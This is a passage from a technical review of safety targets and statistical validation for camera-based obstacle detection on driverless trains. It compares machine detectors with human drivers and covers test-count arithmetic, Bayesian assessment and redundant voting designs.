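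| Target | One obstacle per 1,000 hours | Per 10,000 hours | Per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 3, below 10⁻⁷ per hour | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| SIL 2, below 10⁻⁶ per hour | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| SIL 1, below 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| safe.trAIn | 1% | 1% | 1% |

On a quiet enough line, a train would just meet the SIL 1 figure with its cameras switched off. A target set per obstacle has the opposite weakness, because it allows ten times as many deaths on a line where people trespass ten times as often.

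The encounter rate is also hard to determine. It depends on whether one counts suicides and people who cross well ahead of the train, and it differs between kinds of obstacle. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß report in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* that safe.trAIn treated detecting people on the track and detecting large objects that endanger the train as separate tasks. Rosić and colleagues asked Serbian train drivers which obstacles matter and how they react to each, then used their answers and accident statistics to propose criteria for the safety requirements.

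The percentage of obstacles a system detects means little unless the distance is also given. The target detection range in the safe.trAIn project was 600 m, but the test system did not reach it, according to the assessors at TÜV NORD. In their summary, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, TÜV Rheinland assessors Röhrig and Walter (2025) judged detection in the tests too poor for the intended use.

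### The legal case for using the driver

Under the Common Safety Method, a developer can compare the new system with a reference system that already counts as safe enough, instead of choosing a numerical target. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a train driver can be that reference system. The regulation requires only similar functions and interfaces, and a reference system may cover only some of the hazards. A developer can therefore split the driver's work into functions, such as noticing an object and judging whether it is an obstacle, and compare driver and machine on each one.

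The system's outputs are clearly similar to the driver's, since both sound a horn and apply a brake. Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that the inputs are also similar when the system uses a colour camera, which is comparable to the human eye. If an assessor accepts this, a camera-based system needs only a fairly simple comparison of performance for each function. LiDAR has no human counterpart, so a developer who uses it has to show at least the same level of safety through another reference system or an explicit risk estimate. Adding LiDAR therefore lengthens the legal argument, even though the extra sensor probably makes the train safer.

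The other conditions for a reference system, such as an acceptable record in similar operating conditions and surroundings, are harder to satisfy. Drivers have a long record, but signalling, fences and operating rules contributed to it. Tagiew and Balaji also warn that measurements from other parts of the world may not meet the condition of similar surroundings. A camera resembles an eye as an instrument, but similar interfaces do not lead to similar mistakes. A driver who has never seen a person lying between the rails will still recognise one, while a network trained on upright people may not.

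The comparison also needs a figure for the driver's performance. The regulation accepts safety analyses or an evaluation of safety records. Tagiew and Balaji consider records the most realistic source, but operators rarely publish them. Simulators and field experiments are less realistic because obstacles appear far more often than in service. Tagiew and Balaji rank human reliability analysis last. This desk method derives the probability of an error from the type of task. Thomas and Conrad mention a commonly assumed figure of this kind, a human error probability of 10⁻³. They write it as a rate per hour, though such probabilities normally refer to a single task. If the figure applied to each obstacle, a detector could miss one in 1,000, a limit ten times stricter than the safe.trAIn target.

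### What drivers did in two simulators

The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research funded the ATO-Sense project to measure drivers' performance directly. Its public data set, which Tagiew and Balaji describe, contains 711 decisions by 43 qualified train drivers. Twenty-five drove in a simulator at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and eighteen in one at the Technical University of Berlin. They drove at 40, 100 or 160 km/h on straight track, and occasionally a cube with 90 or 180 cm edges appeared about 800 m ahead. Some cubes were the orange of German railway safety jackets, and others were a duller brown. Drivers had to sound the horn as soon as they saw a cube. The experimenters had told them they would not hit it and need not brake.

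*When Something Is in the Way* (Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues, 2023) gives the reaction times for the DLR group. In the table, "on sight" means driving without a train protection system, and PZB is the older German system, which acts only at certain points along the line.

| Condition | Median reaction time |
|---|---|
| Cube of 180 cm / 90 cm | 1.45 s / 4.91 s |
| High / low contrast | 2.0 s / 2.54 s |
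| 160 / 100 / 40 km/h | 1.77 s / 2.29 s / 8.08 s |
| On sight / ETCS / PZB | 1.29 s / 1.91 s / 4.49 s |

In Wasle and colleagues' statistical model, a small cube nearly tripled the reaction time. Driving at 40 km/h rather than faster, and driving with a train protection system rather than on sight, each slightly more than doubled it, while low contrast increased it by about a quarter. Age and years of experience made hardly any difference. The model explained a little under half of the variation in reaction time.

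Drivers may have taken eight seconds to react at 40 km/h simply because a slow train takes longer to get close enough for the cube to look large enough to notice. At every speed, the typical driver sounded the horn a little over 700 m from the cube. The distance travelled before the driver reacted was also similar, at 90 m in 8.08 seconds at 40 km/h and 79 m in 1.77 seconds at 160 km/h. Wasle and colleagues had expected slower reactions at low speed for a different reason, because earlier research found that drivers look from side to side more when they go slowly. The distance comparison is only rough, since the medians pool different cube sizes and routes.

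The differences between protection systems are also hard to interpret. The drivers who drove on sight at DLR saw only large cubes, though they were still faster after the model adjusted for size. There was no significant difference between PZB and ETCS in the model. Seventy people who were not train drivers watched videos of the same approaches online, and they were slower on the PZB route even though they had no instruments to look at. Wasle and colleagues suspect the scenery was the reason, since that route had more curves, plants and buildings to attract attention.

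These reaction times are probably better than drivers would achieve in service. The drivers knew that cubes would come, and on the main DLR routes they met eight in about 35 minutes. A driver on a real line may work for months without meeting an obstacle. The DLR display also made the task easier. Tagiew and Balaji report that the 90 cm cube at DLR filled 6.72 arcminutes when it appeared, the same angle as a real cube at about 460 m. In the Berlin simulator it filled 3.78 arcminutes, which is about right for 800 m.

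The most serious gap is that neither the project report nor the cleaned data give the number of cubes that drivers never reacted to. The published reaction times cover only the cubes that drivers noticed, so they show how fast drivers reacted but not how often they missed a cube. A target like safe.trAIn's 1% requires that rate. Tagiew and Balaji think the public raw data or further experiments could provide it.

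### How far drivers see on real track

Field measurements give much shorter distances than the simulators. The values below, which Tagiew and Balaji collected, are medians unless marked as averages.

| Object | Distance at detection | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m | German field experiments |
| Passenger car, by day | 300 m | German field experiments |
| Person, by day | 240 m | German field experiments |
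| Person or car at night, with or without safety jacket | under 60 m | German field experiments |
| Adult-sized target in clear air | 323 m on average (147 to 600 m) | Russian field experiments |
| Child-sized target in clear air | 186 m on average (106 to 320 m) | Russian field experiments |
| Fallen tree | 60 m (50 to 130 m) | Japanese accident records |
| Fallen rock | 30 m (7 to 100 m) | Japanese accident records |

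Contrast explains part of the spread. In another set of German experiments, drivers noticed a panel of 0.4 m² at 240 m when it barely stood out from its background, and at more than 750 m when the contrast was about four times as high. The Japanese figures are short partly because they come from accidents, so they leave out the rocks and trees that drivers saw in time to stop.

At the deceleration of 0.7 m/s² used earlier, a driver who sees a person at 240 m and brakes at once can stop in time from about 66 km/h. At night, when the driver sees the person at only 60 m, the limit is about 33 km/h. Trains routinely run at several times that speed in the dark, which railways accept because they rely on people staying off the track.

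Comparing a driver with a machine by typical detection distance can still mislead, because, as Tagiew points out, the distances vary less for computer vision systems than for people. The Russian drivers noticed the same adult-sized target anywhere between 147 and 600 m. In an invented example, a camera system with the same average might detect nearly every target between 280 and 360 m. It would not match the drivers' earliest sightings, but it would also avoid their late ones, so it would be safer on a line where trains need 250 m to stop.

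### Most collisions happen anyway

Lahneche and colleagues (2024) analysed accident records from an unnamed European region from January 2022 to January 2024. Tagiew and Balaji report that drivers in these records avoided about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16 to 40%) and about 12% across all conditions.

The low share of obstacles that drivers avoid in good visibility, 28%, probably reflects braking distance more than eyesight. A driver can see a person at 300 m and still hit them because the train needs 800 m to stop, or because the person stepped out at the last moment. Eyesight does help explain why the share is only 12% overall. That average implies that drivers avoid fewer than 12% in poor visibility, and trains do not brake so much worse at night or in fog that this could explain the drop. A machine has the most room for improvement in those conditions.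 However, the region is anonymous and the interval wide, and the true shares could well be higher because near misses leave less trace in the records than collisions.

The share of collisions avoided is a poor measure of a detector because it also depends on whether the train could have stopped in time. Suppose there are 100 people on the track, 70 of whom no train could have avoided. A driver stops in time for 28 of the other 30, and a machine for 24. The overall rates, 28% and 24%, are close, and the real study's confidence interval was too wide to distinguish them. Yet the machine failed in six of the cases where timely detection would have saved a life, and the driver in only two. A fair comparison would count only the encounters in which timely detection could have changed the outcome.

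Even a machine that passed this test might not be acceptable. A network repeats its errors on every train that runs the same software, whereas a driver who glances down at the desk makes a single mistake. After an accident, the recorded images may show that the victim was in plain view for twenty seconds. Matching human drivers may be enough under the Common Safety Method, but it is unlikely to satisfy the victim's family or a court. Thomas and Conrad conclude from the low share of avoided collisions that using the driver as the reference should be reconsidered.

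The standard could require the system to detect obstacles as well as drivers do on average, and separately limit repeated failures. For example, it could require that no foreseeable group of obstacles, such as children or people lying down, has a miss rate far above the rest. This would keep the useful part of the comparison with drivers and also cover the kind of error that drivers do not make.

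### A menu of measures

DIN (2025), the German standards body, published DIN SPEC 91516 in July 2025 to give these comparisons a common basis. It compares the eye and the camera on properties including field of view, brightness range, colour, sharpness and speed. It sorts the driver's work into functions, among them predicting collisions, reading signals, recognising the position of switches and noticing damage. Its performance measures include the probability of failure on demand or per hour, reaction time, time to collision, distance to the obstacle and the rate of avoided accidents. It also describes ways to measure a driver's performance and collects sample results.

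Whether a detector passes can depend on which measure is used. A detector that notices every person, but only within 200 m, has a perfect score for failure on demand and a mediocre one for distance. On a line where trains run at 160 km/h, it may prevent no collisions. No chapter of the document prescribes a required value or specifies which measure takes precedence, so an applicant still has to defend both choices before the assessment body.

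### Distance and false alarms on one chart

Tagiew objects to the miss rate because it records only whether a detector finds an obstacle, not how far away. He argues that on a railway every metre of that distance matters, and that sounding the horn and braking are worthwhile however late they come. Of the 695 people whom moving trains accidentally killed or seriously injured in the EU in 2021, 36.5% survived, although German risk analysis assumes that a train kills anyone it hits.

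His proposed metric is therefore the distance by which a system has detected a given percentage of obstacles, plotted against the number of false alarms per hour. At 50 percent, this is the median detection distance. At 99 percent, it is the distance by which the system has detected all but one obstacle in a hundred. An obstacle noticed only on impact counts as missed. Changing the detection threshold moves a system along its curve. A better system has a better curve, so it may reach the same distance as another system with one false emergency stop every 10,000 hours instead of every 1,000.

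Braking and the horn have separate limits because their false alarms have different consequences. For braking, Tagiew adopts a limit of 10⁻⁴ false alarms per hour from the older German project KOMPAS. For the horn, he suggests 10⁻² per hour, since a needless blast causes no delay and only annoys the neighbours. At these rates, a fleet of 500 trains that each run 15 hours a day would make about three false emergency stops every four days and sound the horn needlessly about 75 times a day.

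The limit for braking allows only one false alarm to trigger the brakes in 10,000 hours, during which a camera that takes 25 frames a second delivers 900 million frames. Developers can make the limit easier to meet by requiring a detection in several consecutive frames, but the train then travels further before it brakes. If a train at this limit meets a real obstacle once every 10,000 hours, about half of its emergency stops for obstacles will be unnecessary. A driverless train also has nobody on board to confirm that the track is clear. Tagiew expects that trains will need an impact sensor so that the system can refute a false detection.

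He even calls avoiding false stops the primary goal and timely detection the secondary one. That ranking is plausible as a claim about which problem is harder to compute, but not as a safety authority's order of priorities. Still, the two aims overlap more than one might think. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals of a perception system, alongside recognizing people and objects.

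The metric is a proposal that Tagiew published to collect data and criticism, and the curves in his paper describe imaginary systems. A curve also depends on the obstacles, weather, speed and track in the test recordings, so two curves are comparable only if both systems were tested on the same recordings. The required detection distance also varies by line. Where bends in the track limit the view to 600 m, a longer range brings no benefit. The metric does not determine how many needless horn blasts at night are acceptable to save one trespasser's life, but it expresses that trade-off in numbers that residents, operators and authorities could debate.

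### What the driver's eyes leave out

All these measures consider only what the driver can see and how quickly they react. Train drivers and their colleagues describe the job differently. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight people from the British railway, including drivers, route designers and safety staff, recruited through ASLEF, the train drivers' union. The sample is small and the union has an interest in keeping drivers, but the reasons the interviewees gave are specific enough to check.

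A car driver reacts to signs as they appear, while a train driver has to know the signals, crossings and station speeds kilometres in advance. Learning a new route takes weeks or months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam. A driver who knows that children cut across the line behind a certain school will look there before anything is visible. A test of reaction times to cubes on an unfamiliar simulated route does not measure this knowledge. A developer could put some of this knowledge into a digital map, but the map would have to include the places where people trespass.

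The interviewees liked the idea of aids for the driver, such as a display that projects signal information onto the windscreen, but they saw little reason to remove the driver. An aid also needs to meet a much less demanding target, because the driver is still there to notice what it misses.

Matching the human driver is a far stricter standard for reading signals than for detecting obstacles. Hunter and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers of British passenger trains pass a signal at danger at a rate of 1 in 43,000. Software held to the driver's standard would have to match that figure, so a 1% failure rate would be far too high. Drivers do so well partly because signals are in known places and are designed to be seen, which isn't true of obstacles. A single safety target for the whole perception system would therefore be too lenient for signals or unachievable for obstacles.

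Several interviewees saw safety as a property of the whole railway. A union safety officer brought up the 2020 derailment near Stonehaven in Scotland, where a train ran onto debris washed onto the track from a badly built drain. Better drainage would have prevented the accident, but Hunter and colleagues think that early detection of the debris would hardly have been practical. For some hazards, then, the cheapest way to bring the hourly rate down to its target is to make encounters rarer by building a fence or clearing a slope, without changing the software.

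The same officer added that the railway also has a duty to stay open, because people who cannot take the train will drive, "and that means overall there's more risk that day." The same reasoning applies to a driverless train that stops too often for shadows, and to a detection target so strict that a line without enough train drivers runs fewer trains.

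## Can testing alone show that the target is met?

The safe.trAIn target allows a detector to miss one obstacle in a hundred. The most direct way to show that a detector meets it is to put obstacles on a track, drive a train towards them and count the misses. A probability calculation gives the number of encounters needed, which is modest for a 1% target but rises steeply for stricter ones. The calculation depends on assumptions that camera tests easily violate.

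### How many encounters without a miss

Let *p* be the probability that the detector misses an obstacle. If *p* is the same every time and the encounters are independent, the chance of detecting *n* obstacles in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A detector that misses 1% would get through 100 encounters without a miss 37% of the time, so 100 successes prove little. The tester needs enough encounters that a detector this poor would rarely pass, and the usual limit for "rarely" is 5%:

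(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 1% the result is 298.1, so the detector must find 299 obstacles out of 299. This test has 95% confidence, meaning that a detector with a miss rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. The probability that a detector that passes has a miss rate below 1% need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible such a low miss rate was before the test.

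A tester can allow for one miss by adding the chance of exactly one, *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none. For a detector that misses 1% of encounters, the sum drops to 5% at 473 encounters. Allowing two misses raises the number to 628. The tester has to choose the number of permitted misses in advance. Someone who plans 299 encounters with no misses, sees one and then continues to 473 gives the detector a second chance to pass, which raises the probability that it passes from 5% to about 7.6%.

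A detector that meets the target can still fail the test. One that misses 0.5% of obstacles, half the permitted share, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. To have a 95% chance of passing, a detector would have to miss no more than about one obstacle in 5,800. A test that allows no misses is the shortest, but a developer whose detector is only slightly better than the target should choose a longer test that allows some.

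### From encounters to hours

For a hazard rate λ, the chance of no dangerous failure in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), which falls to 5% after about 3/λ hours. At the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, that is 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years of one train running continuously. A fleet of 500 trains that each run 15 hours a day would need eleven years to run that long in total, and nobody could change the software during that time.

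Nearly all those hours would pass without an obstacle and so could not reveal a miss. If a train meets a dangerous obstacle every 10,000 hours, the same target permits one miss in 1,000, and 2,995 encounters without a miss are enough. A test crew staging six encounters an hour would finish in about 500 hours. This calculation depends on knowing the encounter rate. If trains actually meet dangerous obstacles every 1,000 hours, the detector may miss only one in 10,000, and the crew has done a tenth of the necessary tests.

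Staging does not shorten the test for false alarms, because they can occur only on clear track. Showing that a system meets the limit Tagiew adopts, 10⁻⁴ false emergency stops per hour, takes about 30,000 hours without a false stop. One train would need more than three years to run those hours, but the fleet of 500 would need only four days, so false alarms are the easier error to measure in ordinary running with a driver on board.

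### Sixty conditions, 17,940 encounters

A detector that misses 1% of obstacles on average can still miss half the people in fog. To rule this out, a tester has to test each combination of conditions separately. Four kinds of weather, three of light and five of obstacle make 60 combinations. At 299 encounters each, they require 17,940 encounters in total. The 2,500 micro-ODDs in the earlier example would require 747,500.

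The detector would also have to be far better than the target to pass. To have an even chance of getting through all 17,940 encounters without a miss, it could miss only about one obstacle in 26,000. A test that allowed some misses would relax this requirement but need even more encounters.

A developer can reduce the number of encounters needed by setting a looser limit for rare conditions. A limit of 5% takes 59 encounters per combination, or 3,540 for all 60. This would catch a detector that misses most people in snow, though not one that misses 3% of them, and an authority has most reason to fear a detector that overlooks a whole group of people. Merging conditions that seem alike reduces the number further, but then somebody has to show that the network also processes them alike, which may not be true even if they look similar to a person.

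### What the calculation takes for granted

A train that approaches a dummy for 20 seconds with a camera taking 25 frames a second records 500 images. That is more than 299, but the images are not independent trials because the train has met only one obstacle.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study test sequences in which each result can depend on the previous one. Besides the overall probability of failure, their model includes the probability that a test fails when the one before it failed. The two are equal if the tests are independent. Suppose a detector misses the obstacle in 1% of frames overall, but after a miss has a 90% chance of missing the next frame too, so misses come in runs of ten on average. Reaching the same confidence then takes about 3,000 frames without a miss. If the chance of a repeat miss is 99%, it takes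 about 30,000. Nobody knows this chance in advance, so the safer practice is to count each approach as one trial. Even separate approaches are not fully independent if the crew makes them on the same afternoon with the same dummy at the same crossing.

Staged obstacles also differ from real ones. A dummy does not stumble or turn round, and a test crew will rarely place it halfway through a hedge. If the real cases are harder, the bound calculated from 299 successes with dummies does not apply to them.

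The mix of test conditions matters as much as the obstacles. Suppose a detector misses 0.2% of obstacles by day and 10% at night. If 5% of tests but 20% of real encounters happen at night, its average miss rate is 0.7% in testing, which meets the target, but 2.2% in service. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote of conventional software that test cases must be statistically representative of use, and that at the time nobody could convert a reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another.

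Finally, the result applies only to the parameters tested. If the detector misses an obstacle and the developers retrain it, they have a new detector. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a repair can introduce a new fault, that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in it seems to be a long run without failure. Retraining is a more drastic repair than most because it can change every parameter. Repeating the whole test after each retraining also gives the developers more chances to pass by luck. If twenty successive versions all miss exactly 1% of obstacles and each faces 299 fresh encounters, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

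### The classic argument against very low rates

The same arithmetic arose earlier in aviation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Testing until the first failure would take over a million years on average with one computer and 114 years with 10,000, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

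Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined two methods that might seem to make testing practical. The first is to correct each error as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, six corrections had reduced the probability that a program failed on a given input from 0.98 to below 0.001. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the target, and finding the last error alone would take about 340,000 years. The second method is to test faster than real time. If a system receives one input a minute in operation and is tested 1,000 times faster, finding the last error would still take between 19 and 66 years, depending on the program.

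They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can exercise quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, 16 days of testing would be enough. They set this case aside because a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second. An obstacle detector is partly such a system, since obstacles are rare, so 500 hours of staged encounters can replace 30 million hours of running. The exception does not cover the camera's work between obstacles, when it processes 25 frames a second and any of them can cause a false alarm.

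Littlewood and Strigini use a Bayesian approach, in which an assessor expresses their beliefs before the test as probabilities, called the prior, and updates them with the results. If the assessor starts in complete ignorance, a system that has run *t*₀ hours without failure has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running another *t* hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. For an even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours, such an assessor must first see the system run 10⁹ hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini's examples of such requirements include a limit of 10⁻¹² failures per hour for a processor for urban trains.

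A development method's past success gives only limited assurance about the next product. By their formula, if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects and the assessor knows nothing else, the expected probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has about a one in twelve chance of falling short.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers complained that others had credited them with fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They had set none, because what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Cheap computing had since made very long simulated tests possible, but this left doubt about whether the test equipment and the program that judges each answer were correct. For camera images, that program usually relies on boxes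 drawn by people, so labelling errors could limit a claim well before the number of images did. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validation at SIL 4, while another acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### The same sum for cars

The best-known version of the argument is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study of driverless cars. It takes as its benchmark the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, by the formula for failure-free tests. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If driverless cars had deaths at the same rate as human drivers,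 estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

In a 2025 mailing-list exchange, the software researcher Derek Jones objected to the small fleet and called the 400 years silly, because 100,000 cars driven an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked whether a car is safe enough to be deployed in large numbers, and a developer cannot answer that by deploying it in large numbers. This argument is even stronger for railways, which require the evidence before service and have far fewer vehicles.

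Strigini also conceded that all these figures assume that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, which is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case. A claim that fails when every mile counts as relevant evidence will also fail when only some miles count.

### What earlier evidence can save

The count of 299 leaves out what developers already know about the detector before track testing, from validation results, simulations and the design rationale. Bayesian methods can include such knowledge in the prior, but the usual versions require a full probability distribution over possible miss rates, which few people could justify. Assessors tend to pick a mathematically convenient distribution, and when a test produces few or no failures, that arbitrary choice can determine the result.

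Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, need only a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the detector misses at most one obstacle in 1,000". Many curves fit that statement, and the method uses whichever leads to the least favourable conclusion. For a test without failures, the worst curve places the 90% exactly at the goal of one in 1,000 and the other 10% just above the limit that the tester wants to prove. With prior confidence θ in a goal ε, the confidence after *n* successes that the miss rate is at most *p* is

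θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The table applies this formula to the 1% target, with 95% confidence after the test.

| Confidence before the test | Encounters if the goal is 0.1% | Encounters if the goal is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83 | 149 |
| 50% | 326 | 585 |
| 10% | 569 | 1,021 |

An assessor with strong prior confidence needs 83 encounters instead of 299, while one with weak confidence needs well over 299. With a goal of 0.1%, the method reduces the number of encounters only if the assessor starts out at least 56% confident. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. To show that a car matches the human death rate, a developer who is 90% confident that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under Kalra and Paddock's method. A developer who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

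The saving is justified only if there are good grounds for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues would accept simulations, past experience with similar systems and, above all, a simple safety subsystem without machine learning that engineers can verify by conventional means. In a car, such a subsystem can monitor the driving and bring the car to a safe stop. Obstacle detection has no such backup, so it lacks the best argument for a strong prior. Validation scores could support a weaker prior, provided the developer does not also count the same images as test results.

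The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, however much testing is done, because the assessor has said nothing about miss rates below it. Failures greatly increase the amount of testing required. In a case with 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for Kalra and Paddock's, because it makes no optimistic assumption about where the true rate lies in the permitted range.

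### After retraining or a change of line

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to a new software version or a new city. The assessor also states how confident they are that the vehicle is no less safe after the change. In their example, the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe, all those miles count and the new version needs no further tests. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, far more than the original test.

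The last figure seems worse than the assessor would get by discarding the old evidence and starting afresh. Zhao and colleagues explain that starting afresh would require 90% confidence that the new version meets the safety goal, and the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. That belief is hard to justify for a retrained detector without testing, so developers who retrain often would carry over little of their evidence.

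More recent work looks for intermediate solutions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) criticises the habit of keeping or discarding all old evidence when a vehicle moves to a new environment, and instead counts a weighted part of it. So far it offers a numerical example. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes another approach, "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys vehicles in stages. Each stage carries little risk, and each failure-free period supports a longer prediction for the next. A railway could start with a few trains in a yard at low speed. The paper also mentions preliminary work on programs that sort inputs into two groups, a task closer to obstacle detection than estimating a death rate per mile is.

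### Looking for a class of obstacles that nobody tested

All these methods treat the detector as a closed box and only count its successes and failures. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) also use information from inside the network in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. They consider plain random sampling unsuitable because a trustworthy estimate of a very small error probability would require very many images. Their example is a driverless freight train running at up to 120 km/h.

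They first divide the images that the network labels as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other while the network labels every image in between as an obstacle. The classes follow from the network's arithmetic, so a class need not correspond to a category such as "person" or "car".

The test then follows the coupon collector's problem, a puzzle about how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set of picture cards. With ten equally common cards, the collector needs about 29 packets on average. If one card appears in only one packet in 1,000, the average rises to about 1,000, because the collector usually finds all the other cards long before the rare one. In the test, the packets are images of real obstacles drawn at random from a large database, and the cards are the network's classes.

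1. The tester draws images until every known class has appeared at least once. If a substantial number of images fit no class, the network is failing to recognise those obstacles. The developers then retrain it, work out the new classes and start again.
2. The tester repeats such runs many times and notes how many images each one took. This gives the number of images within which nearly every run covers all classes.
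3. The tester supposes that the runs have overlooked a class of obstacles that the network calls clear, and that a random obstacle falls into it with probability *p*ᵤ. The probabilities of the known classes shrink by the factor 1 − *p*ᵤ to make room for it.
4. From these probabilities, the tester calculates how many runs would almost certainly have included the supposed class, and carries out the extra runs. If it still does not appear, the tester concludes with the stated confidence that no class of that size is missing.

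*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller version. It adds the probability of an undiscovered class to the probability of the known misses and assumes, to be safe, that the network misses everything in the undiscovered class. In a worked example, a test with about 450,000 images limits an overlooked class to about one in 100,000 obstacle images. Plain random sampling needs about 370,000 images to estimate a miss rate near 4% to within 0.1 percentage points. Peleska and colleagues can accept a 4% miss rate for a single network because their design combines several detectors.

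The class test follows the same arithmetic as failure-free trials. The chance that *n* independent images all avoid the supposed class is (1 − *p*ᵤ)ⁿ, which for 450,000 images gives a 95% limit of about one in 150,000 without any reference to classes. The extra effort provides evidence that the test images reached every known region of the network. Peleska and colleagues argue for the method on that ground, since with plain sampling it is hard to justify that the images are representative.

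That evidence is useful, but it shows how the network performs on the database rather than on the line. If the database contains no people lying in snow, the test will never include them, however many images are drawn. Gleirscher and colleagues simply assume a large database and independent draws from it. They also replace some of the network's operations with smooth approximations to compute the classes, so a developer would have to show that the classes hold for the network that runs on the train. If developers retrain on the images that failed, they need new images for the next test.

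Neither 2023 publication applies the test to a trained railway detector. Gleirscher and colleagues report no experiment and leave the cost for later work. Peleska and colleagues based their figures on invented class data, with ten types of obstacle and at most two on the track at once, because no public collection of real railway obstacles existed. They planned to test a standard network such as YOLO next, using OSDaR23 and artificially altered images. OSDaR23 has only about 1/300 of the annotated frames their example needs, and many come from the same recorded sequences.

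## Can several imperfect detectors make a safe system?

Demonstrating a very low miss rate directly takes far too many test encounters, so designers try to combine several mediocre detectors into one good one. If two detectors each miss 4% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only 0.16% of the time, but that independence is hard to achieve.

### Two channels in a module, three modules on a train

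Gleirscher and colleagues designed such a system for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. They chose that limit because they knew of no reliable failure figures for camera-based detection on faster trains. The system is built from two-channel modules, and each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. One channel runs a trained network. The other uses conventional image processing, in which people write the rules, though a second network trained differently could replace it.

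A small conventional program, the voter, compares the two results. If either channel reports an obstacle, the module does too. If the channels give different distances, the voter passes on the shorter one. If they disagree for long, the voter also reports a fault.

The train carries three modules with differently trained networks and different image-processing software. A second voter lets the train proceed only while all three modules report a clear track, and otherwise applies the brakes. A module reports a clear track only when both its channels do, so any one of the six channels can stop the train.

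This makes misses rare but false alarms frequent. If the six channels raise false alarms at different moments, their rates add up. Tagiew adopts a limit of one false emergency stop in 10,000 hours. To stay within it, each channel could raise only one false alarm in 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years of continuous running.

Peleska and colleagues suggest that better channels would later allow two-out-of-three voting, in which two agreeing modules are enough. Suppose each module raises one false alarm an hour, lasting one second. The unanimous rule would stop the train three times an hour, whereas the majority rule would stop it only about once in 600 hours if the false alarms are unrelated, because two would have to overlap. But under the majority rule the train would hit any obstacle that two of the three modules miss.

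### From 4% to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The risk calculation starts with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a dangerous event to the faults that could cause it. Here the event is a report of a clear track when an obstacle is present. This can happen if the two channels contradict each other and the voter mishandles the contradiction, or if both channels fail at once through their cameras or their recognition software. Gleirscher and colleagues require SIL 4 development for all the conventional parts, so they leave design errors in those parts out of the calculation and consider only hardware faults and recognition errors.

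A Markov model then quantifies the tree. It describes a module as a set of states, with a rate for each transition between them, for example when an obstacle appears or when fog or dirt spoils the picture. Each channel records an image, interprets it and sends its result to the voter, with some chance of a fault at every stage. A program adds up the probabilities of all paths that end in an unnoticed miss. The miss rates of the two channels stay in the formula as unknowns, so a developer can insert measured values later.

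For their example, Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4%. Published reports suggested to them that neither kind of channel yet got below 2%. Sensor and voter faults turn out to matter so little that the result is nearly a plain multiplication:

- One module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of obstacles.
- All three modules miss 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
- With two obstacles or spoilt pictures a day, the hazard rate is 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

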